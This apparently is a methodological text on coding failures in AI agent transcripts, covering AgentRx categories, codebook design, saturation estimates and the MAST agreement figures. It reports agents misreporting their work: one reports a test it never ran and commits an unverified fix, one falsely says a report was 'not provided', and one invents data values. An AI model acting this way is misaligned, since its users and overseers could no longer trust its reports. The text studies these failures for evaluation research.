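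Three annotators read the runs step by step. On the first pass they marked every failure, defined as any point where the agent made no progress towards a correct outcome. For each, they noted the step, an open code and a reason. On the second pass they chose the critical failure step and gave it exactly one category. They compared new codes with old ones and merged related codes from time to time. After reaching saturation and freezing the definitions, they recoded the earlier runs and coded the rest, including the whole held-out set.

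The table gives the nine categories with the number of critical failures in each, worked out from the percentages in the paper.

| Category | What happens at the critical step | 125 runs behind the categories | 45 held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction/plan adherence failure | The agent departs from a correct plan or policy | 26 | 15 |
| Invention of new information | It adds, alters or omits information without support | 9 | 8 |
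| Invalid invocation | It makes a malformed tool call | 0 | 1 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It draws a wrong conclusion from a result | 37 | 15 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misreads the user's goal and plans for the wrong one | 10 | 3 |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacks information the task requires | 21 | 0 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user asks | 5 | 1 |
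| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or website blocks the agent | 9 | 1 |
| System failure | A tool or endpoint is unreachable | 8 | 0 |

Some of these distinctions are subtle, so the researchers turned each definition into a short set of yes/no questions. To label a step as an invalid invocation, for example, a coder has to find an explicit syntax or validation error and rule out a network fault or a login page as the main cause.

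To measure agreement, all three annotators independently coded the same 30 runs. Pairwise Cohen's kappa was 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, with a reported mean of 0.89. These values are high for nine categories, but all 30 runs came from the three sources that had shaped the categories, so the values don't measure how well coders agree on unfamiliar material. The paper doesn't report agreement on the choice of step separately from agreement on the category. The annotators also used their disagreements to refine the definitions afterwards, so the values apply to a slightly earlier codebook than the final one.

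The held-out set is better evidence that the categories transfer, since the annotators could place almost all of its 45 runs (44, going by the percentages) without adding any. It's a fairly easy test to pass, though, because a coder with nine broad categories can usually find one that fits. Nobody open-coded the 45 runs to see what categories a fresh reading would produce. One category, under-specified intent, may describe a weakness of particular tests more than a tendency of agents. It was the critical failure in a third of the τ-bench runs but doesn't occur in the held-out set at all. In one of the τ-bench cases, the task never said which of several black lamps the customer wanted, and the annotators listed the simulated user as the party at fault.

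Annotation was slow, averaging 20 minutes for a τ-bench run, 22 for a Flash or held-out run and 24 for a Magentic-One run, for a total of 62.5 hours across all 170 runs. That total matches one reading of each run, so it excludes the extra readings for the agreement check.

The researchers then checked an automated system, also called AgentRx, against the annotations. The system turns tool specifications, policies and the run so far into checkable rules, then gives a judge model a list of violations. With GPT-5 as the judge, it found the exact critical step in 43% of τ-bench runs, compared with 30% without the list. It reached 83% on Flash, where the median run has three steps, but at best 36% on Magentic-One. Even when three people using a checklist agree closely, a model may have trouble reproducing their annotations.

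### Every failure, the first or the critical one

A coder can record every failure in a run, only the first, or only the critical one, and the choice can change which problem looks most common. The table shows the results of each rule for the date-parser run and for a Magentic-One run for which *AgentRx* prints the full list of failures. In the Magentic-One run, a browsing agent repeatedly fails to find arrival times for a particular date, and the orchestrator then keeps proposing to ask by email.

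| Rule | Date-parser run | Magentic-One run |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure | Seven, at steps 1, 4, 5 and 9–12 | 22: ten failures to follow instructions, twelve misreadings of the user's intent |
| First failure | Step 1, the guessed path | Step 5, instructions not followed |
| Critical failure | Step 4, the guessed cause | Step 5, instructions not followed |

If you count every failure in the Magentic-One run, misread intent looks like the main problem, but it doesn't appear under either of the other rules. The choice of rule also matters across the 125 runs the categories are based on. The annotators marked 295 failures in the Magentic-One runs, 55 in Flash and 52 in τ-bench. Magentic-One accounts for 73% of these failures but only 35% of the critical ones, largely because its runs are long and its agents repeat themselves.

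Counting every failure is still the best choice for studying how errors lead to one another, and it keeps the errors that an agent recovered from. Coders need a rule for repeated failures, because ten unsuccessful searches for the same arrival time could reasonably count as one episode.

Recording the first failure is quick, but that failure can be harmless. *AgentRx* compares its own annotation of a run with the one in Who&When, which places the failure at step 3, where a browsing agent couldn't open some documents. The orchestrator worked around this by handing the job to a file-handling agent. According to the *AgentRx* annotators, the run became unrecoverable only at step 33, when the file-handling agent tried to read a file path that it had made up. A developer who relied on the step 3 label would improve document access and might still see the task fail.

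The critical failure step avoids this problem and gives one label per run, so the percentages add up to 100. It also requires the most judgement, because the coder has to know the whole run and decide what would have happened if that step had gone differently. *AgentRx* describes this step both as the first "unrecoverable" failure and as the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover", and the two descriptions can lead to different labels. In the date-parser run, the agent never recovers from its guess at step 4, so the second description points to step 4. But the agent could have recovered at any point before the final message by running the right test, so a coder who takes "unrecoverable" literally would choose step 12. A codebook should include an example that shows which reading to use.

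### One expert and a page of notes

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe a much lighter procedure for teams that run an AI product, which they teach to engineers and product managers and last revised in September 2026. One domain expert, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents, reads transcripts and writes free-form notes about whatever looks wrong. At first, the expert records only the first failure in each run, because it often causes the later ones. The expert then groups the notes into categories and counts them.

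The guide on hamel.dev recommends that the expert annotate at least 30 transcripts before looking at any suggestions from an AI agent. Early guesses from a model can bias the expert, who may then miss failures that only someone familiar with the product would notice. After the expert's first annotations, the agent can search a larger pool of roughly a hundred transcripts for similar failures, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. The guide also advises against writing a detailed list of criteria before reading, because reviewers then check the list and overlook everything else.

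Two further pieces of advice depart from grounded theory as sociologists practise it. Reviewers should record faults unrelated to the model, such as the lack of a feature to supply a parcel's tracking link. They should also wait to ask why an error occurred until they have decided which problems to fix. Postponing that question keeps the notes descriptive and the reading fast. *Error analysis to find failure modes*, Strick van Linschoten's (2025) notes from the pair's course, allows about an hour for 100 transcripts, or 36 seconds each. *AgentRx* took more than thirty times as long per run, though many product conversations are presumably shorter than its agent runs.

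The guide's phrase "first upstream failure" usefully refines the first-failure rule. The first failure in the date-parser run is at step 1, but nothing later results from it, so a careful expert would skip it and note step 4. In practice, this brings the expert close to the critical failure step without the second pass.

A small team that relies on one expert gets a consistent standard and a list of things to fix by the end of the day. But nobody else has checked the expert's reading, and an outsider can't tell a sound category from a personal dislike. Late failures are also undercounted. If most runs contained an early wrong guess, the expert would mostly record those guesses and might never note that the agent reports tests it didn't run, which could be the more serious fault for a user who trusts the final message. The longer procedure in *AgentRx* gives outsiders a chain of labelled errors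 to inspect, a measure of agreement between coders, and data for testing automated tools. A researcher who wants to publish a claim about agents needs most of that, while a team deciding what to fix this week usually doesn't.

### Coding what went right

Both procedures focus on failures, so a coder who followed either strictly would leave five of the twelve steps in the date-parser run uncoded. The idea that the agent corrects only what produces an error message came from those five steps. Without the codes at steps 2 and 7, the coded run shows only unchecked guesses, and the coder has no reason to ask why the agent checked at some steps and not others.

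A recovery should have its own code, with a note of what triggered it, what the agent changed and whether the change worked. At step 7, the trigger is a NameError, the change is an added import, and the file then loads. *AgentRx* includes failures that agents later overcame, but its records list only the failures, not the recoveries. In the run with the invented file path, the orchestrator's successful switch to another agent appears only in the annotators' explanation, so a researcher couldn't use the records to count how often such a switch works.

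Ordinary successes need less detail, and the only ones worth coding are those where the agent could plausibly have gone wrong, such as reading the parser before editing it at step 3. Successes also need to be recorded for the grid recommended in the guide on hamel.dev, which has the last successful stage of each run in the rows and the stage of the first failure in the columns. In the guide's example from a system that writes database queries, 12 failures fall between generating a query and executing it, and only 2 between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry.

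Some successes are also only partial. The import check at step 6 correctly showed that the edited file loaded, but it could not have revealed that the parser still misread the date. Coding the step as "verifies its work" would make the run look better than it was. The code "checks that the edited file loads" records what the agent did, and the next coder can still ask what it should have checked.

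## Grouping codes into categories and deciding when to stop

The date-parser run produced eleven codes, with steps 2 and 7 sharing one. Thirty such runs might produce two hundred codes, a list too long to use for comparing agents or planning repairs. The coder has to group the codes into categories, write down what each category covers, and decide when further reading isn't worth the time.

### Two groupings of the same codes

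The table sorts the eleven codes by the stage of work in which they occur and by mechanism. Mechanism here means how the agent's action relates to the evidence it had, not what happens inside the model.

| Code | Stage | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| opens a guessed path | Locating | Acts on a guess |
| reads the parser before editing | Locating | Gathers relevant evidence |
| corrects course after an explicit error | Locating, editing | Responds to an error |
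| names a cause without seeing the test fail | Diagnosing | Acts on a guess |
| edits on an unchecked guess | Editing | Acts on a guess |
| checks that the edited file loads | Testing | Gathers relevant evidence |
| lists the tests | Testing | Gathers relevant evidence |
| runs a test unrelated to the change | Testing | Accepts weak confirmation |
| takes an unrelated pass as confirmation | Testing | Accepts weak confirmation |
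| commits an unconfirmed fix | Delivering | Accepts weak confirmation |
| reports a check it did not run | Delivering | Misreports its work |

A developer who works from the stage column will notice that testing went wrong when the agent picked a test file. The obvious repair is to have the scaffold run the user's named test after every edit. That would have exposed the bad fix in this run, but the agent would still guess at causes, and the repair wouldn't help with tasks that have no tests.

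Someone working from the mechanism column will notice guesses at three different stages. They might require the agent to reproduce the reported failure before it edits anything, which addresses the source of the timezone mistake. This adds work on easy tasks, where many guesses are harmless. For example, the guessed path at step 1 wasted only one command.

Stages are much easier to label automatically. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) divides coding runs into locating, patching and validating, with finer symbols for events such as a second edit to the same file. A script assigns nearly all of these labels by matching text in the log. It would count step 9 of the date-parser run as a passed validation because the agent ran a test and got no error, and it cannot detect that this was the wrong test.

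Jarmak (2026), in the book-length guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defends stage labels because each one directs the investigator to different evidence. The investigator checks whether the agent had represented the goal and its constraints for a planning failure, and whether it turned a sound plan into the intended commands for an execution failure. A single "reasoning failure" category would have a large count but give little idea of where to look. A coder can record stage and mechanism in separate fields and count whichever suits the question.

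### Condition, action and consequence

Practitioners often use "axial coding" to mean only grouping codes into categories. Lenny's Newsletter, for example, teaches product teams a version in which an expert reads the notes and sorts them into themes. Corbin and Strauss also want coders to identify the condition, action and consequence for each category.

- **Condition:** the agent has changed something, and a check that doesn't bear on the change is easy to run and passes.
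- **Action:** it treats the pass as proof that the change works.
- **Consequence:** it stops looking and commits, and the user receives a broken parser with an assurance that it works.

Writing the category out like this shows its gaps. One run can't show what the agent would have done if the currency test had failed, or if `test_dates.py` had been the only file in the directory. The next step is to look for runs where either of these conditions holds.

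A real case from Gao and colleagues shows how the scheme can separate incidents that look alike. While repairing an issue in Django, a web framework, SWE-agent wrote that testing the change would be prudent, noted that it couldn't run a Django server, and submitted anyway. The result was an unverified fix, as in the date-parser run. But here the agent had recognised that it had no adequate check, and a developer would respond by providing a working test environment, which the date-parser agent already had.

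Gao and colleagues then looked for the Django pattern in 32 further runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the link with failure is still tentative.

### Writing the codebook entry

Other people can use a category once it has a written entry. The entry below has the parts most coders need.

| Part | Entry |
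|---|---|
| Name | Accepts weak confirmation |
| Definition | The agent treats a check as showing that its change works, although the check would have given the same result if the change were wrong. |
| Apply when | The transcript contains both a check with its output and a later statement or action, such as a commit, that treats the change as working. |
| Do not apply when | The agent claims only what the check shows ("the file loads"). It runs no check before submitting (use "submits without checking"). It reports a check it never ran (use "misreports its work"). |
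| Clear example | Steps 9–11 of the date-parser run: the currency tests pass, the agent writes "Tests pass, so the fix works", and it commits. Count one instance. |
| Borderline example | In another run the agent runs the date tests, and they pass, but the only date in them is 05/05/2025, which reads the same in either order. Apply, because the check could not have failed. |

The borderline example is more useful than the clear one because coders could reasonably disagree about it, since the agent chose the right file and may deserve some credit. The ruling follows the definition, which concerns what the check could show, not how sensible the choice was. The "do not apply" row names the category to use when this one doesn't fit.

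### When to merge and when to split

Coders should probably merge two categories if they can't point to lines in a transcript that would put an incident in one and not the other. Jarmak also wants categories to describe failures that need different measurement or investigation, so separating two categories isn't useful if the next step would be the same for both.

"Names a cause without seeing the test fail" and "edits on an unchecked guess" are a good pair to consider merging. They were kept separate in the memo at step 5 because an agent could guess and then test the guess. Merging them loses little if every guess in the next thirty runs leads straight to an edit. But if some agents test their guesses first, the codes should stay separate, because the difference between them shows which agents checked before editing.

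A category needs splitting when its incidents arise under different conditions or need different repairs, as with the Django run. If a category can't be defined without an "or", it often needs splitting.

Rarity alone doesn't always justify merging a code. Gao and colleagues consolidated or removed some low-frequency codes when they cut the finest level of their codebook from 146 categories to 120, which is sensible for a vocabulary that many people will share. But in a study of failures, a single run in which an agent deletes a user's data deserves its own category. When codes are merged, the originals should stay in the file beneath the new category, so that undoing the merge doesn't mean rereading everything.

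### The chance of missing a behaviour

Deciding when to stop is partly a question of probability. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, each randomly drawn run lacks it with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* runs lack it is therefore

(1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of missing it in 30 runs | Chance of missing it in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
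|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 299 |

For rare behaviours, the last column is close to 3 divided by *p*, which is easy to work out in one's head.

These figures are optimistic because they apply to one behaviour at a time and assume that the coder notices it whenever it occurs. If ten unrelated behaviours each occur in 2% of runs, a coder who reads 100 runs has about a 76% chance of missing at least one. If the coder overlooks a 2% behaviour half the time, it is as hard to find as a 1% behaviour, and the chance of missing it in 100 runs rises from 13% to 37%.

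Repeated attempts at the same task can also reduce the effective sample size. If the hundred runs are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the behaviour depends on the task, the coder has closer to ten independent observations than a hundred.

### Stopping rules and unseen codes

Researchers seldom know *p* in advance, so they usually stop when new codes become scarce. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes Francis and colleagues' rule of analysing an initial sample of, say, ten interviews, then stopping once three more have produced nothing new. Guest, Namey and Chen proposed a percentage, which *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives on the Impact of Allied Health Student Placements* applies to interviews about Australian care homes. Researchers divide the number of new codes in the latest batch by the number in the first set, and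 stop at 5% or less. If the first 20 runs gave 40 codes, they would stop when a batch added two or fewer. Lu and colleagues' automated pipeline similarly stops once additions make up a small enough share of its codebook edits for several rounds.

Coders can easily pass such tests too early. A coder who stops after thirteen runs has a roughly even chance of never having seen a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs.

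Coders can also reach saturation by recording less. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as kinds of fruit. They defined saturation as the point where their model predicted less than one new item per extra person. Reaching it took a median of 75 people (range 15 to 194), and fewer when each person contributed less. Ten people's full lists covered 95% of the most salient items, but three answers from each of them covered only 53%. Similarly, if a coder records only the first failure in each run, the list of codes will probably settle quickly while most of the material goes uncoded.

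The codes that have turned up only once are a more useful warning. Suppose that after *n* runs, *Q₁* codes have occurred in exactly one run and *Q₂* in exactly two. Then, approximately,

new codes expected in the next run = *Q₁* / *n*

codes still unseen, at least = *Q₁*² / (2*Q₂*)

The second formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the number of unseen codes. Both formulas rely on the idea that codes seen once are similar to codes that were narrowly missed, so a long list of codes seen once implies that many others remain unseen. With 100 runs, 12 codes seen once and 6 seen twice, the coder should expect a new code about every eight runs and at least 12 codes still unseen.

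These estimates are rough when the boundaries between items are unclear. In Weller and colleagues' data, 33 people named 62 fruits, and a method that uses the overlap between lists gave an estimated total of 73. But 36 people named 151 characteristics of a good team leader, and two methods gave estimated totals of 261 and 1,165. Agent behaviours are more like leadership characteristics than fruits, because the coder decides where one ends and the next begins. Coders should remove duplicates before estimating the total, because otherwise every rewording of an old code counts as a new code seen once.

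### No new codes and no new understanding

*Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers use "saturation" to mean quite different things. Many mean that new data produce no new codes. Glaser and Strauss originally meant that new data no longer add to the properties of a category, which is harder to achieve. *AgentRx* uses the easier standard of no new codes.

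After sixty date-parser runs, a coder may have created no new codes since the fortieth and still not know whether agents accept weak confirmation less often when the relevant test is quick to run. Another sixty runs with the same tests won't answer that question, because the coder needs to compare runs with slow tests to runs with fast ones. This is why Glaser and Strauss told researchers to seek out varied groups before calling a category saturated.

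When to stop depends on whether researchers are looking for new categories or new codes. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), a grounded-theory study based on interviews with 27 software developers, reports that no new theoretical categories emerged after the first 12 interviews. The other 15 still produced 309 new codes, about 21 each. However, the researchers coded only passages in those 15 interviews that were relevant to their eight existing categories. This weakens the claim about categories, since a ninth would have had to come from the passages they left uncoded.

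Saunders and colleagues also object that saturation is a prediction about data nobody has looked at, and that it results from the coder's own decisions, so it can't be evidence that those decisions were good. They recommend treating it as a matter of degree. Instead of "we reached saturation", a study of transcripts could report something like "the last 40 of 120 randomly drawn runs added nine new codes but no new categories". Francis and colleagues recommend a graph of the cumulative count, which lets readers judge saturation for themselves.

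### The hundred-transcript rule

*Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course* (2025), a participant's notes from Husain and Shankar's course, gives the best-known minimum, 100 transcripts, but adds that this isn't a hard rule. The figure is meant to show teams that reading 10 or 15 won't be enough.

Jarmak, who adopts the method for coding agents, calls the figure "an unmeasured protocol choice". In Jarmak's account, one observational study and one practitioner's method support the procedure, and no controlled result shows that following it improves an agent. Jarmak still recommends it because it gives a team an auditable way to turn its own runs into categories. The first hundred runs can provide a vocabulary and labelled examples, but not a reliable rate for rare failures.

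The formula justifies the number better than its origins do. A hundred random runs give a 95% chance of catching any particular behaviour that occurs in at least 3% of runs. That is enough for a team that wants to fix its most common failures, but a researcher looking for sabotage or data loss that occurs in one run in a thousand would need about 3,000 runs. Published studies have often used about a hundred runs. Zhao and colleagues cite two earlier datasets of runs on terminal tasks, with 93 and 120 runs.

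The advice to review a hundred transcripts has also loosened. Husain and Shankar's guide to error analysis now calls that number a "useful guardrail", since an AI agent can pick out the most informative transcripts once the expert has annotated the first 30. If those 30 were chosen at random, the expert would have a 21% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of transcripts. The agent might find it, but if it looks mainly for failures like those already annotated, it is least likely to find new kinds. Annotating a few randomly chosen transcripts from the remaining 70 would help guard against this with little extra work.

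### Act-ONOMY and the living codebook

Act-ONOMY, the taxonomy that Gao and colleagues published in 2026, is much larger, with 10 actions, 46 subactions and 120 leaf categories. For example, the action "executing" includes the subaction "terminating", which includes the leaf "terminate rollout with submission".

The researchers built their categories from papers rather than transcripts. They began with six categories from CoALA, a framework that describes language agents in terms from cognitive science. A language model extracted sentences about agent behaviour from peer-reviewed papers, and after review 565 sentences from 20 papers remained. The model suggested a code for each sentence, and six of the researchers accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded the suggestions. The number of top-level actions rose from 6 to 13, then fell to 10 as the team merged and reorganised them.

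Whether this is still grounded theory depends partly on the school. Glaser would object to starting with a framework such as CoALA. Charmaz, whose approach Gao and colleagues follow, is more accepting of researchers' prior ideas. Seven new top-level categories appeared during coding, so CoALA didn't determine the result, but it did influence it. Some subactions have no supporting sentences. The team also kept "learning" and "reflecting" separate, partly because CoALA defines learning as a lasting change to the agent, although the papers often used the terms interchangeably, which is normally a reason to merge them.

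The choice of data is a bigger difficulty. Papers are legitimate to code, but they are evidence of how researchers describe agents. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions may emphasise what an agent is designed to do and omit behaviour that appears only in transcripts. Some of the evidence isn't about agents' behaviour at all. For example, the evidence for the leaf "override peer agent's decision" is a sentence about a clinician overriding an AI's choice of treatment. The corpus was also fixed in advance, so there was no theoretical sampling. The result is a taxonomy, made with grounded-theory coding, that doesn't explain why agents do what they do. It is useful for describing activity but is a poor substitute for open coding of one's own runs. For step 10 of the date-parser run, the nearest leaf is probably "conclude success from evidence", which omits that the evidence was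 irrelevant.

The categories also fit transcripts less well than they fit papers. When two authors independently coded 20 new sentences from papers, Cohen's kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions. For 90 quotations from transcripts, agreement between human coders was 0.81 for actions but only 0.44 for subactions and 0.27 for leaves. The drop for subactions is large, although the test on papers used only 20 sentences.

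To check saturation, the team had set aside 116 sentences from seven further papers. They used 30 of these to clarify the definitions, then had a language model apply the finished codebook to all 116. No new actions appeared, and the new subactions were minor variations on existing ones. The researchers claim initial saturation for actions, near-saturation for subactions and none for leaves. It is appropriate to make a separate claim for each level, but the check is easy to pass. Most new cases fit into broad categories, as the held-out runs did in *AgentRx*, and a behaviour described in one paper in ten has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven. Gao and colleagues also applied the codebook to 3,455 descriptions from 211 papers. The upper levels stayed fairly stable while new leaves kept appearing.

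Because the leaves are unfinished, they keep a "living" taxonomy in a public repository. A user downloads the current version and runs a tool that compares each new behaviour with the codebook. If nothing fits, the tool proposes a new leaf or, more rarely, a higher category, which the user can add to a local copy immediately. Users can submit additions of general interest for the maintainers to review and include in a numbered release.

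This is more honest than declaring the list complete, and it lets researchers share discoveries that would otherwise stay in separate codebooks. But Gao and colleagues warn that a widely used vocabulary can constrain how people describe behaviour that doesn't fit it. A procedure that mostly adds leaves will also rarely lead anyone to question the ten actions above them. A more immediate problem is that a new release can change the counts. If it splits a leaf in two, that leaf's frequency falls even though no agent has changed, so a study that compares agents has to code every run with the same release and name that release.

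## Refining the codebook until several coders agree

The person who writes a codebook entry has just read the transcripts behind it and fills gaps in the wording from memory, but a second coder has only the wording and may apply it differently. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when three annotators applied the first draft of its taxonomy, MAST, to the same five transcripts, Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After the annotators reworked the definitions, kappa was 0.92 on five new transcripts.

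### The refinement cycle

In each round, the coders use the same version of the codebook to label a small batch of transcripts separately. They then compare labels, work out the reason for each disagreement, and revise the codebook where its wording was at fault. The next round uses transcripts that none of them has coded, because they would remember their decisions about the old ones and agree even if the new wording were no better.

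When coders disagree, it helps if each one writes down, before any discussion, which lines they relied on and which rule they applied. These notes usually show what went wrong. This is better than settling the disagreement by a vote, which produces a label but leaves the cause in place, so the same disagreement will come back in the next batch.

| Cause | What the notes show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
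| Slip | One coder missed a line, and agrees as soon as someone points it out | Correct the label and leave the codebook alone |
| Missing context | The coders had different material in front of them | Give both the same files and code again |
| Vague definition | They cite the same lines and the same rule but read the rule differently | Reword the rule and add the case as a borderline example |
| Overlapping categories | They cite the same lines and different rules, and both rules fit | State which category takes precedence, allow both labels, or merge the two |
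| Real ambiguity | They agree on the lines and on what the rules mean, and still differ | Keep both readings and mark the incident as doubtful |

Disagreement caused by missing context is easy to mistake for a problem with the definitions, but rewording them won't resolve it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) describes a legal task in which the lead agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert report because the report was "not provided". Another agent listed in the lead's directory had the report, but the lead never contacted it. A coder who has only the lead's transcript will read the note as honest, while a coder who has every agent's files will see it as a false claim.

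The entry for "accepts weak confirmation" in the previous section is an example of a vague definition. Suppose an agent reopens the file it has just edited, writes "looks right" and commits. One coder counts rereading as a check and applies the category, while another thinks a check has to involve running something and chooses "submits without checking". The entry doesn't cover this case, so it needs another line on whether rereading counts as a check.

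A published codebook can still contain overlapping categories. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "issue misleading" for tools that look for a bug in the wrong place because the person who reported it suggested a wrong solution, and "issue interference" for tools that adopt a misleading suggestion when writing the repair. A tool that follows bad advice about both where the bug is and how to fix it fits both categories. Coders could assign several failure modes to one case, so they didn't have to choose between categories, but as a result the failures (342) outnumber the issues (150).

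Some cases stay doubtful however well the categories are defined, because a sharper definition would move the border between two categories and leave some other run on it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was pooling results from earlier studies and couldn't read the numbers in one study's tables. It made up values from fragments of text and assumed baselines, and labelled the step a reconstruction. Fei and colleagues classify this as invented results, but note that some of the inputs were genuine and that the case borders on their category for circular validation.

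Coders shouldn't write a new rule after every disagreement. A codebook with a special rule for each awkward incident fits the transcripts it was developed on very well but is hard to apply to other transcripts.

### Building MAST

In a multi-agent system, several agents with separate roles, such as programmer and reviewer, work on a task by exchanging messages. Cemri and colleagues collected just over 150 transcripts from five of these systems, with more than 30 from each. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, HyperAgent imitates an engineering team, AppWorld coordinates agents that operate services such as email, and AG2 is a general framework that they used for mathematics problems. They chose the systems for variety and call this theoretical sampling, although that term means choosing new data to clarify the emerging categories.

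Six experts did the open coding until they reached saturation, which took each of them over 20 hours. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines. If the six had divided 150 transcripts equally, 20 hours would allow 48 minutes for each transcript, or about 300 lines a minute. They must have skimmed a good deal, so MAST probably covers failures that are obvious in the conversation better than subtle ones.

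The experts grouped their codes into a first taxonomy, and three annotators then tested and refined it in three rounds of five transcripts. After the poor result in the first round, they rewrote, split, merged, added and deleted failure modes until they agreed on which ones were present in each transcript. They reached the kappa of 0.92 in the second round, and 0.84 in the third with the same taxonomy and five new transcripts. Resolving disagreements took about 10 hours, not counting the labelling.

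The final list has 14 failure modes. Five concern the design of the system, such as repeating finished steps or losing the conversation history. Six are breakdowns between agents, and three concern checking, such as stopping too early. A coder can tell some modes apart only by tracing information back through the transcript. When an agent lacks a piece of information, for example, the coder has to choose between three modes: another agent withheld it, the agent ignored a message that contained it, or the system dropped it from the history.

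### What the 0.88 and the 0.79 measure

Most people who cite MAST give its agreement as 0.88. In the introduction to an earlier version of the paper, Cemri and colleagues write that three annotators reached this figure after independently labelling 15 transcripts. But agreement averaged 0.67 over all three rounds and exactly 0.88 over the last two, so the figure appears to describe ten transcripts and to leave out the first round, where agreement was 0.24. The current version attributes the figure to "the final rounds", which is more accurate, but no longer gives a value for each round. The omission matters because the 0.24 is the most instructive number in the study. Experts had spent more than a hundred hours on the first draft of the codebook, and three people still couldn't apply it consistently.

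The corpus has also grown, from a little over 200 transcripts in the earlier version to more than 1,600 in the current one, which a judge model labelled. The human coding is still based on the original 150 or so, so the 0.88 does not describe the larger set. Cemri and colleagues also renamed the first group of failures from "specification issues" to "system design issues". The new name shifts the blame from the instructions to the people who built the system, and it could change how a coder classifies a doubtful incident even if the definitions stay the same.

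Cemri and colleagues report a second figure, 0.79, to show that MAST works on two systems that were not used to build it, OpenManus (tested on exam questions) and Magentic-One (tested on GAIA). Their paper gives two conflicting accounts of where this figure comes from. In the introduction, they cite it after describing how they applied their judge-model pipeline to the new systems. In the methods section, they describe a round of agreement between human annotators, after which they left the taxonomy unchanged. Agreement with the judge model would show that a model can reproduce people's labels (on the original systems, its kappa with the experts was 0.77), while agreement between annotators would show that people can apply the finished categories to unfamiliar material. The methods section is more specific and is probably right, but anyone who cites the 0.79 as human agreement should mention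 the conflict.

### Testing a frozen codebook

Coders who discuss a transcript until they agree will agree on that transcript regardless of how good the codebook is. To avoid this problem, Cemri and colleagues used new transcripts in every round. Their third round used an unchanged taxonomy, so it comes close to testing a frozen codebook, but it still has three weaknesses.

The coders had themselves spent hours arguing over the definitions. They shared rulings that may never have been written down, such as whether rereading a file counts as a check, and a newcomer wouldn't know them. The batches were also tiny, since five transcripts and 14 modes give each coder only 70 yes-or-no decisions. Withheld information made up less than 1% of the failures in MAST's data, so ten transcripts may well have contained no case of it, and the coders would have agreed only that it was absent. Agreement also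 varies widely between small batches, so a team that repeats the cycle until the figure is high will tend to stop on a batch that scored well by chance. Cemri and colleagues did run another round after agreement reached 0.92, which is better practice than stopping there.

A proper test needs little extra equipment:

1. Give the codebook a version number and stop editing it.
2. Draw transcripts that no coder has read. A category that occurs in 5% of runs needs about 200 random runs to produce ten cases, so it makes sense to add runs that a search has flagged as likely and report those separately.
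3. Recruit at least one coder who took no part in the discussions, and hand over only the written codebook and its examples.
4. Code without conferring, and calculate agreement for each category before anyone changes a label.
5. Publish the result even if it is poor. If it leads to a revision, these transcripts become development material and the next test needs new ones.

Researchers skip the third step. In MAST and in the two studies below, the coders whose agreement was reported had also helped revise the codebook.

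### Agreeing on the step as well as the failure

Liu and colleagues studied three tools that try to repair real bugs in Python projects. Two doctoral students first read 50 transcripts from one tool and merged their separate notes into nine categories, which took about 100 person-hours. Four coders then worked through 150 failed cases, with two coders on each. They had to choose one or more failure modes, mark the step where the decisive failure appeared, and write down its cause and effect. This took another 620 person-hours, or roughly two hours per coder per case.

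Kappa between pairs of Liu and colleagues' coders ranged from 0.72 to 0.77, lower than MAST's 0.88, but their task was harder. MAST's annotators decided only whether a failure mode occurred somewhere in a transcript, so two of them could agree on "step repetition" with different steps in mind. Liu and colleagues' coders had to pick the same decisive step to agree, and a fifth of one tool's failed runs lasted more than about 54 rounds. Their result is more useful to a developer who wants to know where to intervene, despite the lower kappa.

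Coders could propose a change to the codebook at any time through the labelling web page. Any colleague could confirm it immediately, and all four reviewed the proposals as they came in. This let coders report gaps while the case was fresh in their minds. But the definitions could then differ between the tenth case and the hundredth, and Liu and colleagues don't describe recoding the early cases. Their kappas therefore probably combine labels made under several versions of the codebook. A team can change its codebook during labelling if it records the version with every label and rechecks the affected cases at the end.

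### Failures that leave no trace

Fei and colleagues had eight combinations of model and scaffold each carry out 100 research tasks, from hypothesis to written report. Their codebook has 45 failure patterns. Three experts labelled a stratified sample of 50 of the 800 runs, then revised the patterns. They repeated this for five rounds and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the last. Their account doesn't make clear whether each round used new runs or the same 50. If it was the same 50, the experts were partly remembering earlier discussions by the fifth round.

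The origin of the patterns is also unclear. The main text credits experts who read complete runs without a checklist, but an appendix says the patterns were derived from a judge model's free-form reports. If the appendix is right, the 0.85 shows that people can apply categories a model helped to produce, but it is weaker evidence that they would have found those categories themselves.

Coders agreed more on some of the 45 patterns than on others. Some failures are easy to see because they leave two files that contradict each other. In one run, the agent claimed in its report to use advanced equations for gravitational waves, but the code contained a hand-written polynomial instead. "Lack of adversarial perspective" is much harder to identify, because the coder has to imagine the objection a good reviewer would have raised and then decide that the agent should have raised it. Fei and colleagues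 group this pattern with twelve others under "cognitive depth and adaptability" and treat all thirteen as lower-confidence throughout.

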